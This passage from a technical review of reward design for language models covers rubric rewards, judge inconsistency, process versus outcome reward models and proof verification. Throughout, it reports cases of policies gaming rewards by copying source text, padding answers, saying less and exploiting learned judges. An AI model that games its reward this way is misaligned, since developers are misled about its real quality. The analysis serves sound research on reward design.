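Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers grew by about three quarters. This happened because a copied sentence is usually supported, so it earns +0.5 for facts. If it has two clauses and both are irrelevant, the relevance reward subtracts 0.6, for a net reward of −0.1. Without that deduction, almost any sentence from the source raises the total reward.

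Without the fact reward, the policy answered directly and stopped using the passages. It had the highest relevance score but made more factual errors than the starting model. Without the completeness reward, the answers were concise and mostly factual but left out useful information.

One test question was how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The passages give about $2 billion as the total cost of the disaster, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping, but no separate figure for raising the ship.

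- **All three rewards:** the answer describes the accident and gives the $2 billion total with a list of what it includes.
- **Without relevance:** it adds the dates of the salvage operation and states the total twice.
- **Without facts:** it says that raising the ship cost about $2 billion.
- **Without completeness:** it gives the total correctly but leaves out the accident. It also gives the ship a delivery date that belongs to its sister ship, the Costa Pacifica.

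The answer from the model trained without the fact reward is the most direct of the four, but it is false. It differs from a supported answer mainly by leaving out what the total includes, so cutting words to make an answer more relevant can also make it false. All four answers omit the most relevant point, which is that the passages lack the figure the user wanted.

Wu and colleagues also kept all three rewards and changed only the weight on relevance:

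| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

At a weight of 0.2, a supported but irrelevant sentence with two clauses gains 0.1 instead of losing 0.1, so copying it increases the reward. Policies trained on precision alone can raise their scores by writing less, but longer answers scored better on facts here because the policy had a source to copy from, and each copied sentence raised the share of correct sentences.

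The scores in both tables come from the reward models used in training, so they partly measure how well the policy learned to maximize those models' rewards. The team also read 30 sets of answers from the three weightings and found the expected pattern in 24.

### From fixed error types to rubrics

Rubrics extend this approach by giving each prompt its own list of criteria, which a general language model then applies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write 7 to 20 criteria from it. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is then:

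reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the judge. This usually worked better. The team says fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

To compare kinds of rubric, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when the judge used in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. HealthBench grades by rubric, which probably favours models trained with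 rubrics, but the method also brought smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions.

Rubrics have a strong bias towards completeness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified the criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% for avoiding something, such as a false claim. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble.

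### Paying for coverage without paying for padding

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop policies from avoiding errors by saying little. In their earlier work, one policy trained with a strict reward for supported claims lost about half of its correct information on one test. In the new study, two language models list the points a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merges the lists. Required points add up to 0.8 to an answer's coverage score, and optional points add up to 0.2 more once the answer covers all the required ones. An answer that covers three of four required points therefore scores 0.6, however many optional points it includes.

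They combined this score, C, with a grounding score, G, which is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. They also added a small reward, R, for answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's. The two policies were Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

| Reward | Fully supported answers, Qwen | Coverage, Qwen | Fully supported answers, Llama | Coverage, Llama |
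|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.6% | 0.364 |
| G only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 51.2% | 0.163 |
| C only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 14.9% | 0.528 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 27.3% | 0.499 | 38.2% | 0.461 |

Rewarding grounding alone made answers more likely to be grounded but less complete. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank so quickly that the team added a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, and rewarding both improved grounding and coverage over the starting model. During Qwen's training, the share of individual claims with support changed much less than the share of fully grounded answers, so many of the extra failures under the coverage reward probably occurred because longer answers had more chances to include an error.

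The evidence that Qwen lost coverage is weaker than it appears in the table. Most of the loss comes from one of the four tests, biographies written from memory, where coverage fell sharply under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. On the other three tests, rewarding grounding alone lowered Qwen's average coverage only from about 0.48 to 0.43. The Llama model lost coverage on all four tests, so its results are better evidence that policies learn to say less.

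*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite failure, in which policies add too much. The method splits each answer into sentences and measures the share that are both necessary and correct. To decide which are necessary, a judge matches sentences to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion is worth one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so five sentences that repeat the same fact get 0.2 each. Sentences with credit below a threshold count as unnecessary.

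They then combined this share, P, with the rubric's coverage, R, using the harmonic mean, as in an F1 score. If one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, a plain average gives 0.5, but the harmonic mean gives 0.18. The table shows the results for medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the final judge.

| Reward | Coverage | Necessary and correct sentences | Length relative to the starting model | Preferred to the starting model |
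|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| Harmonic mean | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The judge's two added criteria were that every part of the answer should be necessary and every claim correct. They barely helped, perhaps because they were only two of many terms in the sum. Giving more weight to criteria about what to avoid did not solve the problem either. A plain average of P and R produced slightly more precise answers than the harmonic mean, but coverage fell to 26.2%.

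The result for overall preference complicates the case for separate rewards. In the final comparison, a reward based on a single judgement of coverage, necessity and correctness together did almost as well as the harmonic mean. The comparison favoured the single judgement, because both measured whether the policy's answers were better than the starting model's. But the single judgement improved coverage much less.

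Judging what is necessary remains hard. On necessity, the judge that Ryu and colleagues used in training correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 on factual correctness. Wu and colleagues' workers also agreed least on relevance.

### Judges that apply the same rule differently

Rubric rewards rely on the judge applying each criterion the same way regardless of the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this by having judges assess criteria one at a time and then all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on about 89% of HealthBench criteria, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs of the same test agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the differences. Changing the order of the criteria could also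 reverse a verdict.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* checked all the criteria together when training its policies, which takes less compute than checking them separately. A policy trained this way may therefore gain or lose reward on one criterion because of an unrelated one.

Judge models can become more lenient when they see many rules at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, along with 500 conversations. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly when the judge saw the full list rather than the rule alone, and they almost always became more lenient. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old.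 Claude Haiku 5.5 decided this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

The team called a judge inconsistent if it found a violation when checking the rules one at a time but cleared the same conversation when given the full list, or the reverse. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57. Some of that increase may occur because more separate checks create more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false report 44% of the time. But this cannot explain why judges became more lenient on individual rules. The study also doesn't establish which verdicts were right, since one rule can legitimately change how a judge should read another.

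Forcing judges to check the rules one by one made three of them more consistent and two less so. Training helped more, reducing one judge's inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to specify which takes priority also helped. But judges can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of rubrics on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

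### Who sets the weights

Researchers usually choose the weights themselves. Wu and colleagues fixed the weight on facts at 0.5 and searched for values of the other two weights that let all three rewards rise during training. Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights for the labels "essential" and "important", but a language model assigned those labels to the criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists other methods, including learning weights from people's preferences, deriving them from correlations among the criteria and adjusting them during training.

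The weights assigned to criteria can have little effect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria, their policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria had more effect than their weights.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. Suppose a judge's scores range from 0.1 for a bad answer to 0.9 for a good one on one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 on another. Meeting the first criterion then raises the reward four times as much as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that such differences arise even when the judge correctly separates answers that meet a criterion from those that do not. The number of criteria also matters, because a rubric with ten items on completeness and one on accuracy gives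 completeness most of the reward, even if nobody intended that.

### Can a weighted sum put truth first?

A developer might want to rule out false answers, however complete they are. An ordinary weighted sum does not express this, as one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics shows. The rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. It has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. With the weights above, the seven criteria add up to 5.3.

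Suppose one answer recommends 500 milliequivalents, more than three times the right dose, but meets every other criterion. It loses 1.0 point and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Another answer recommends 150, explains why a partial correction is safer and warns against overcorrection, but leaves out the formula, the calculation and the patient's details. It scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Training would therefore favour the answer with the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it "compensation" when an answer makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

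Several recent systems set the whole reward to zero for certain failures. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against exploiting the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A large enough penalty in a sum can have the same effect. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, subtracts 1 for each mandatory criterion an agent fails and raises any negative result to zero. The other criteria can add up to at most 1, so a single failure always brings the score to zero.

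This works only if the rest of the reward has a limit. Fine-Grained RLHF subtracts 0.5 for each false sentence and adds 0.5 for each true one, so a long enough answer can offset any number of errors with true sentences.

Even with a veto, a policy can still learn to risk a falsehood. Suppose an answer certainly has no errors and covers 60% of what the user needs. The policy could add a point that raises coverage to 70% but might be false. Let G be 1 if the whole answer is true and 0 otherwise, and let C be coverage, which counts the new point whether or not it is true. The table shows the probability of error above which adding the point lowers the expected reward.

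| Reward | Does every true answer outrank every false one? | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| G | yes | 0% |
| 10G + C | yes | 1% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C | yes | 8% |
| G × C (with some coverage) | yes | 14% |

All four rewards give truth priority when used to compare finished answers, but they differ in how much they encourage a policy to guess. G × C, which can multiply the reward by zero, encourages guessing the most. If an answer covered only 10% of what the user needs and a new point would double that, G × C would favour adding it whenever the risk of error was below 50%. A developer can lower the acceptable risk by giving truth more weight, but completeness then counts for less and less. A policy that is never fully certain of its facts can avoid all risk only by saying nothing.

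Multiplying grounding by coverage (G × C) can also remove the training signal. If every answer that GRPO samples for a prompt contains an error, they all score zero, and the policy can't learn which was best. A sum still distinguishes between them, but it does this by rewarding coverage in answers that contain errors. *From Refuse to Richness* reports that multiplying coverage by grounding hurt performance on other kinds of task, although its main results do not include such a reward. Its summed reward did better on those tasks than grounding alone, but 73% of the Qwen model's answers still contained at least one unsupported or contradicted sentence.

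## Logical flow: readable order and valid inference

A checker can approve every claim in an answer without noticing that one claim does not follow from another. Logical flow involves two separate properties. A text is coherent if its parts are in a readable order and fit together. An inference is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Four short texts show how these properties differ from each other and from truth:

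- **Oysters:** "Everyone who fell ill after the wedding had eaten the oysters. Tom ate the oysters too, so he must have fallen ill."
- **Penguins:** "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds, so penguins can fly."
- **Fractions:** "To simplify 16/64, cancel the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom. That leaves 1/4."
- **Boiling water:** "Water takes longer to boil at high altitudes. The reason is that it boils at a lower temperature there."

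| Text | Reads smoothly | Conclusion follows | Conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oysters | yes | no | unknown |
| Penguins | yes | yes | no |
| Fractions | yes | no | yes |
| Boiling water | yes | no | no |

Tom may have eaten the oysters and stayed well. The fraction 16/64 does equal 1/4, but the same method would turn 13/36 into 1/6.

Raters scoring coherence would probably miss the fault in the first three texts, because OpenAI's summarisation criteria and HelpSteer both define coherence as clear expression. A careful rater might call the boiling-water answer inconsistent, since its reason counts against its conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, however, both sentences got a positive score in the category that covers incoherence.

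Coherence ratings detect muddled order and sentences that make no sense together, but an argument's validity depends on neither. If someone scattered the three statements about penguins across a page of unrelated text, the argument would be hard to read but still valid.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the fraction example would earn full marks. A step reward scores each step of the reasoning and could penalise the cancelling. A process reward model learns to give such scores, usually from steps that people or software have labelled as right or wrong.

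Two early projects collected these labels from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed labellers a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later steps counted as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave labellers the right final answer but no reference solution. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but did not help, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

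These labels cover more than validity. A step can follow logically from the previous one and still get a neutral label because it doesn't help solve the problem.

Labelling by hand is expensive, so many later projects estimate the labels by sampling continuations. A model starts from the step in question and finishes the solution several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

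soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The labels can be too high or too low. After a step cancels the 6s in 16/64, nearly every continuation will reach 1/4, so the invalid step gets a label close to 1. On a very hard problem, a valid first step may get a 0 because the model never finishes the solution. *SCAN* (2025) traces this noise mainly to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations. But a stronger model would not fix the fraction example, because sampling measures a step's value, meaning the chance of ending up with the right answer, rather than its correctness.

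To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. They also tried taking the lowest score, but the product worked better. Four steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 have a product of 0.34 and a minimum of 0.40. Multiplying favours solutions with fewer steps. If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.86 for five steps and 0.54 for twenty, while the minimum is 0.97 for both.

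### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among correct final answers, how often the reasoning contained a wrong step. People judged the reasoning on 200 problems per model.

One version of the model learned to imitate human solutions, which the team counted as training on steps. Another was given only five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and the team chose one either by a majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model.

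| Training | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
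| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

In the first two rows, the models reached the right answer about equally often, but the one trained only on answers made more mistakes in its reasoning. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly works out six masks a day. It then reaches the right answer, 12, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", errors that a person rating coherence would catch.

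The difference in reasoning errors is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. When a mistake counted only if both raters found it, the model trained on answers had an error rate of 7.9%, compared with 4.8% for the other model. When one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

More surprisingly, the outcome reward model, which was trained only to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. This would explain why training on its scores led to far fewer reasoning errors than training on final answers. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

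Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model scored highly, since these were certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection method made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

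They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a competition-level test. The solution that their process reward model ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

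The two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, the team used its large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Labels based only on whether a solution contained any mistake came second, and labels based on the final answer came last, partly because they reward right answers reached by wrong steps.

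The earlier study had found little difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale, because in their data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. They graded the chosen solutions only by the final answer and did not train a policy on the scores. Their experiment therefore shows that step labels help a reward model find right answers, but it does not test whether those labels make a policy reason more soundly.

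### What noisy step labels teach

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared the main sources of step labels. They trained the same kind of 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from people, from a larger language model acting as a judge, and from sampled continuations. They then tested each reward model on finding the first wrong step in a solution, using ProcessBench, and on choosing the best of eight solutions.

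| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error with the share of sound solutions it accepted. Human labels worked far better than the other labels for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them and they covered only one set of problems.

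The damage from noisy labels depended heavily on problem difficulty. On school-level problems, the reward model trained on sampled continuations had an F1 of 74.0, against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On the hardest set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3, finding only 12% of the errors and rejecting 46% of the sound solutions. This would be expected if the model writing the continuations often failed on hard problems, which would have labeled sound steps as wrong.

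The last column has the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy often reaching right answers through flawed steps. A reward model that doesn't penalize such steps will pick more right answers than one that does. They also found that reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that the models had shifted towards scoring outcomes rather than steps. The reversal is weak evidence, though, because the three results are within one percentage point of each other and a simple majority vote did better than all of them, at 66.2%.

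To fix this, the team kept only the examples where the judge model and the sampled continuations agreed on the location of the error. This filtering removed about 60% of the data. The resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### Why outcome rewards took over in mathematics

The models that came to excel at mathematics competitions were trained mostly with rewards for correct final answers, although step rewards had looked like the better method in 2023. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores on leading answer-based competitions within a year.

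One reason is that rewarding final answers takes less work than rewarding steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that an outcome label takes one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. A program can also check any number of final answers without a reward model. Step rewards require someone to decide what counts as a step, and a process reward model has to run during training.

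The more important reason seems to be that a policy can exploit a learned judge, while a program that compares the final answer with the correct one has far fewer weaknesses. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better. They suggest that step scores are noisier, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that policies can raise a process reward model's score without reasoning any better.

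Outcome rewards also discourage bad steps indirectly, as long as bad steps rarely lead to right answers. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are sound, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time. If the answer is a number, the unsound solutions might reach it 5% of the time, so about 5% of the rewarded solutions are unsound. If the question is yes or no, the unsound solutions might be right half the time, so about 36% of the rewarded solutions are unsound.

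Deductive logic puzzles are closer to the second case. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling*, trained outcome reward models on problems where a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. To get more examples of bad reasoning, they told a language model that the answer was "True" when it was not, and it often argued for that answer. They kept the arguments that the same model then failed to recognise as wrong. Adding these examples usually helped the reward model choose better solutions. The researchers acknowledge that labels based on final answers can still reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

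Some methods combine the two kinds of reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for programming tasks. It adds a reward for good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so good reasoning cannot make up for a program that fails.

### Scoring a solution without its question

If a reward model checks whether reasoning solves a problem, hiding the problem should make its scores much less useful. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with public reward models for mathematics. They removed the question, replaced it with a different one, changed the numbers in it, or cut half of the solution's steps. They had each reward model choose among several solutions and counted how often the chosen one had the right answer.

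The table shows averages over four mathematics tests. The first policy is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a process reward model choosing among 16 solutions. The second is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with an outcome reward model choosing among eight.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| The question and the whole solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
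| The solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| The question and the second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| The question and the first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| The solution with a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that removing the question lowered the Qwen policy's score by only 0.4 points, but the reward model had added only 2.1 points with the question. The Llama results are more informative because the reward model made a larger difference there, adding 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. Without the question they were meant to check against, the reward models still provided about 81% of the gain for the Qwen policy and 71% for the Llama policy.

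They conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent, not whether it answers the question. The results only partly support this. A written solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a human teacher could also find many mistakes without seeing the question. The reward models also used the question when they had it. Replacing it with a different one eliminated the gain for the Llama policy, and changing its numbers usually moved the scores more than removing the question did.

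The test does show that much of the score comes from how well the parts of a solution fit together. Scoring this way works in mathematics, where a wrong step usually conflicts with something nearby, but it would work less well on the penguin argument, whose parts fit together perfectly.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a known one, so an outcome reward cannot distinguish good proofs from bad ones. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and judged wrong proofs to be correct. They therefore trained a language model as a verifier, which reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

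The team took 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. The team then trained a verifier to score proofs, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematician's. If the mathematician gave 0.5 and the verifier gave 1, the reward was 0.5.

Under that reward, the verifier could still score well by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. It then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, much like the method that Wang, Liu and colleagues later used to reward both verdicts and reasons. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores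 for the proofs stayed equally accurate. Because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, the increase partly reflects how well it had learned to do that.

The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its self-assessment)

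A rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment earns a reward of 1. A proof with a fatal flaw earns up to 0.24 if the model reports the flaw, and nothing if the model gives it full marks. This encourages the model to look for and fix mistakes before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find. DeepSeek had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. If enough analyses agreed on a confirmed fault, the proof got the lower score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

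Mathematicians graded the final contest results, so this evidence does not depend on the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. These results took a great deal of computing, because the system started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The problems it fully solved were ones where a proof had passed all 64 checks, which suggests that passing was a good sign of rigour. The team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

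A year later, *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. It uses these labels to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Lean's verdicts do not depend on a rater's attention or on whether a later step leads to the right answer. But they apply to the formal version of a step, so a bad translation from prose could still produce a wrong label.

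*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned judge. The model builds solutions from predefined operations, and the program checks that each operation fits its declared inputs and outputs. This check requires no labels, but it covers only what the declarations specify.

### Scoring logic by named parts

A developer can also ask a general language model to judge an answer's logic under separate headings. Two examples come from work on models that answer questions about images.

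Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, define a "logical coherence reward" with four components, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Factual consistency:** the premises match the image and the earlier description.
- **Logical coherence:** the steps connect without gaps.
- **Correct rule application:** the reasoning uses physical, spatial and logical rules properly.
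- **Conclusion validity:** the reasoning supports the conclusion.

In one example, a model has to estimate the height of a kitchen island. A good answer starts from a stool's height of 75 centimetres, adds a visible gap of 20 centimetres and gets 95 centimetres. A bad one takes a height of 90 centimetres and halves it for no reason.

Despite its name, this reward covers truth and validity as well as coherence. It is therefore stricter than an ordinary coherence rating, but because it adds up four scores, a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. The penguin argument would lose the point for factual consistency but could still score 3 out of 4. The oyster argument may have true premises, but it should lose points for its use of logic and its unsupported conclusion, so it would score about 2. A developer who cares more about false premises than invalid steps would want the oyster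 argument to score higher.

Shen and colleagues used this score, along with others for visual and spatial accuracy, to choose pairs of better and worse answers. They trained a model on these pairs with a version of DPO that treats description and reasoning separately. This version beat standard DPO by 4.1% on questions about spatial relations and 9.0% on questions about distances and sizes. The comparison is between two training algorithms, so it does not show how much the logic score contributed.

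In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to notice questions with false premises, such as a question about a dog when the picture shows a cat. They rewarded the model for right answers and for its reasoning, which a language model judged on whether it was coherent, relevant and supported the answer. The model's overall score on their test rose from 75.9 to 79.5. They did not train a version without the reasoning reward, so the improvement could have come from the other rewards or from the supervised training that preceded them.

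### Correct but hard to follow

A proof can be valid and still be useless to a reader who cannot follow it. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can check a text. Uesato and colleagues argue that feedback on steps should favour legible reasoning, because people can approve only steps they understand. Outcome rewards do not depend on whether a reader can understand the reasoning.

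Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large language model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover was rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from.

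When the researchers trained the prover only to get right answers, people with limited time found its solutions harder to check. Training it to write correct solutions that also convinced the small verifier made its solutions easier for people to check, so the verifier seems to have worked as a stand-in for a hurried reader. However, this prover improved less at solving the problems than the one trained only to get right answers.

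Legibility is therefore closer to coherence than to validity, but it isn't the same as either. A solution can be in perfect order and still skip a calculation that the reader can't do mentally. Legibility also differs from persuasiveness, because mistakes are easier to see in a legible text.

### Essays and advice

Most of these methods depend on an answer that someone can check. Sampling continuations requires a known final answer, Lean requires a formal statement, and the prover–verifier game requires someone to know which solutions are right. Career advice or an essay on housing policy has none of these.

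Researchers have extended step rewards to some kinds of prose, mostly text with a fixed structure. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) divides doctors' notes into problems and steps with the help of medical experts. Its reward model gives low scores to an invented treatment, a missing scan and a wrong follow-up date. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a laboratory protocol and the protocol as a whole. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a reward model for tasks where a model looks up documents, and checks both whether a step follows and whether the documents support it. The errors in the clinical notes are mainly factual, so catching them would not show that a reward model can judge an argument.

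One obstacle to labeling the steps in an essay is that ordinary arguments leave premises unstated, so the label depends on which premises the rater is willing to supply. Take the advice "Rents are rising faster than wages, so you should buy a flat." Strictly, the conclusion doesn't follow. It would follow with the added premise that people should buy whenever rents rise faster than wages, but that premise is doubtful. One rater could call the step invalid, and another could call it valid but based on a bad assumption. Even the correct explanation of why water boils sooner at high altitude assumes the same stove and the same starting temperature, which every sensible reader supplies.

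The usual ways of combining step scores, taking their product or their minimum, also fit proofs better than essays. A proof's steps typically depend on earlier ones, so one bad step can ruin the result, but an essay often gives several independent reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose an answer advises someone to see a doctor about a mole because it has changed colour, because it bleeds, and because moles grow at full moon. If the reasons score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, both the product and the minimum are about 0.05, yet either of the first two reasons is enough to justify the advice. If the scores are instead independent probabilities that each reason is sufficient on its own, the probability that at least one is sufficient is 1 − (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95), or more than 0.99.

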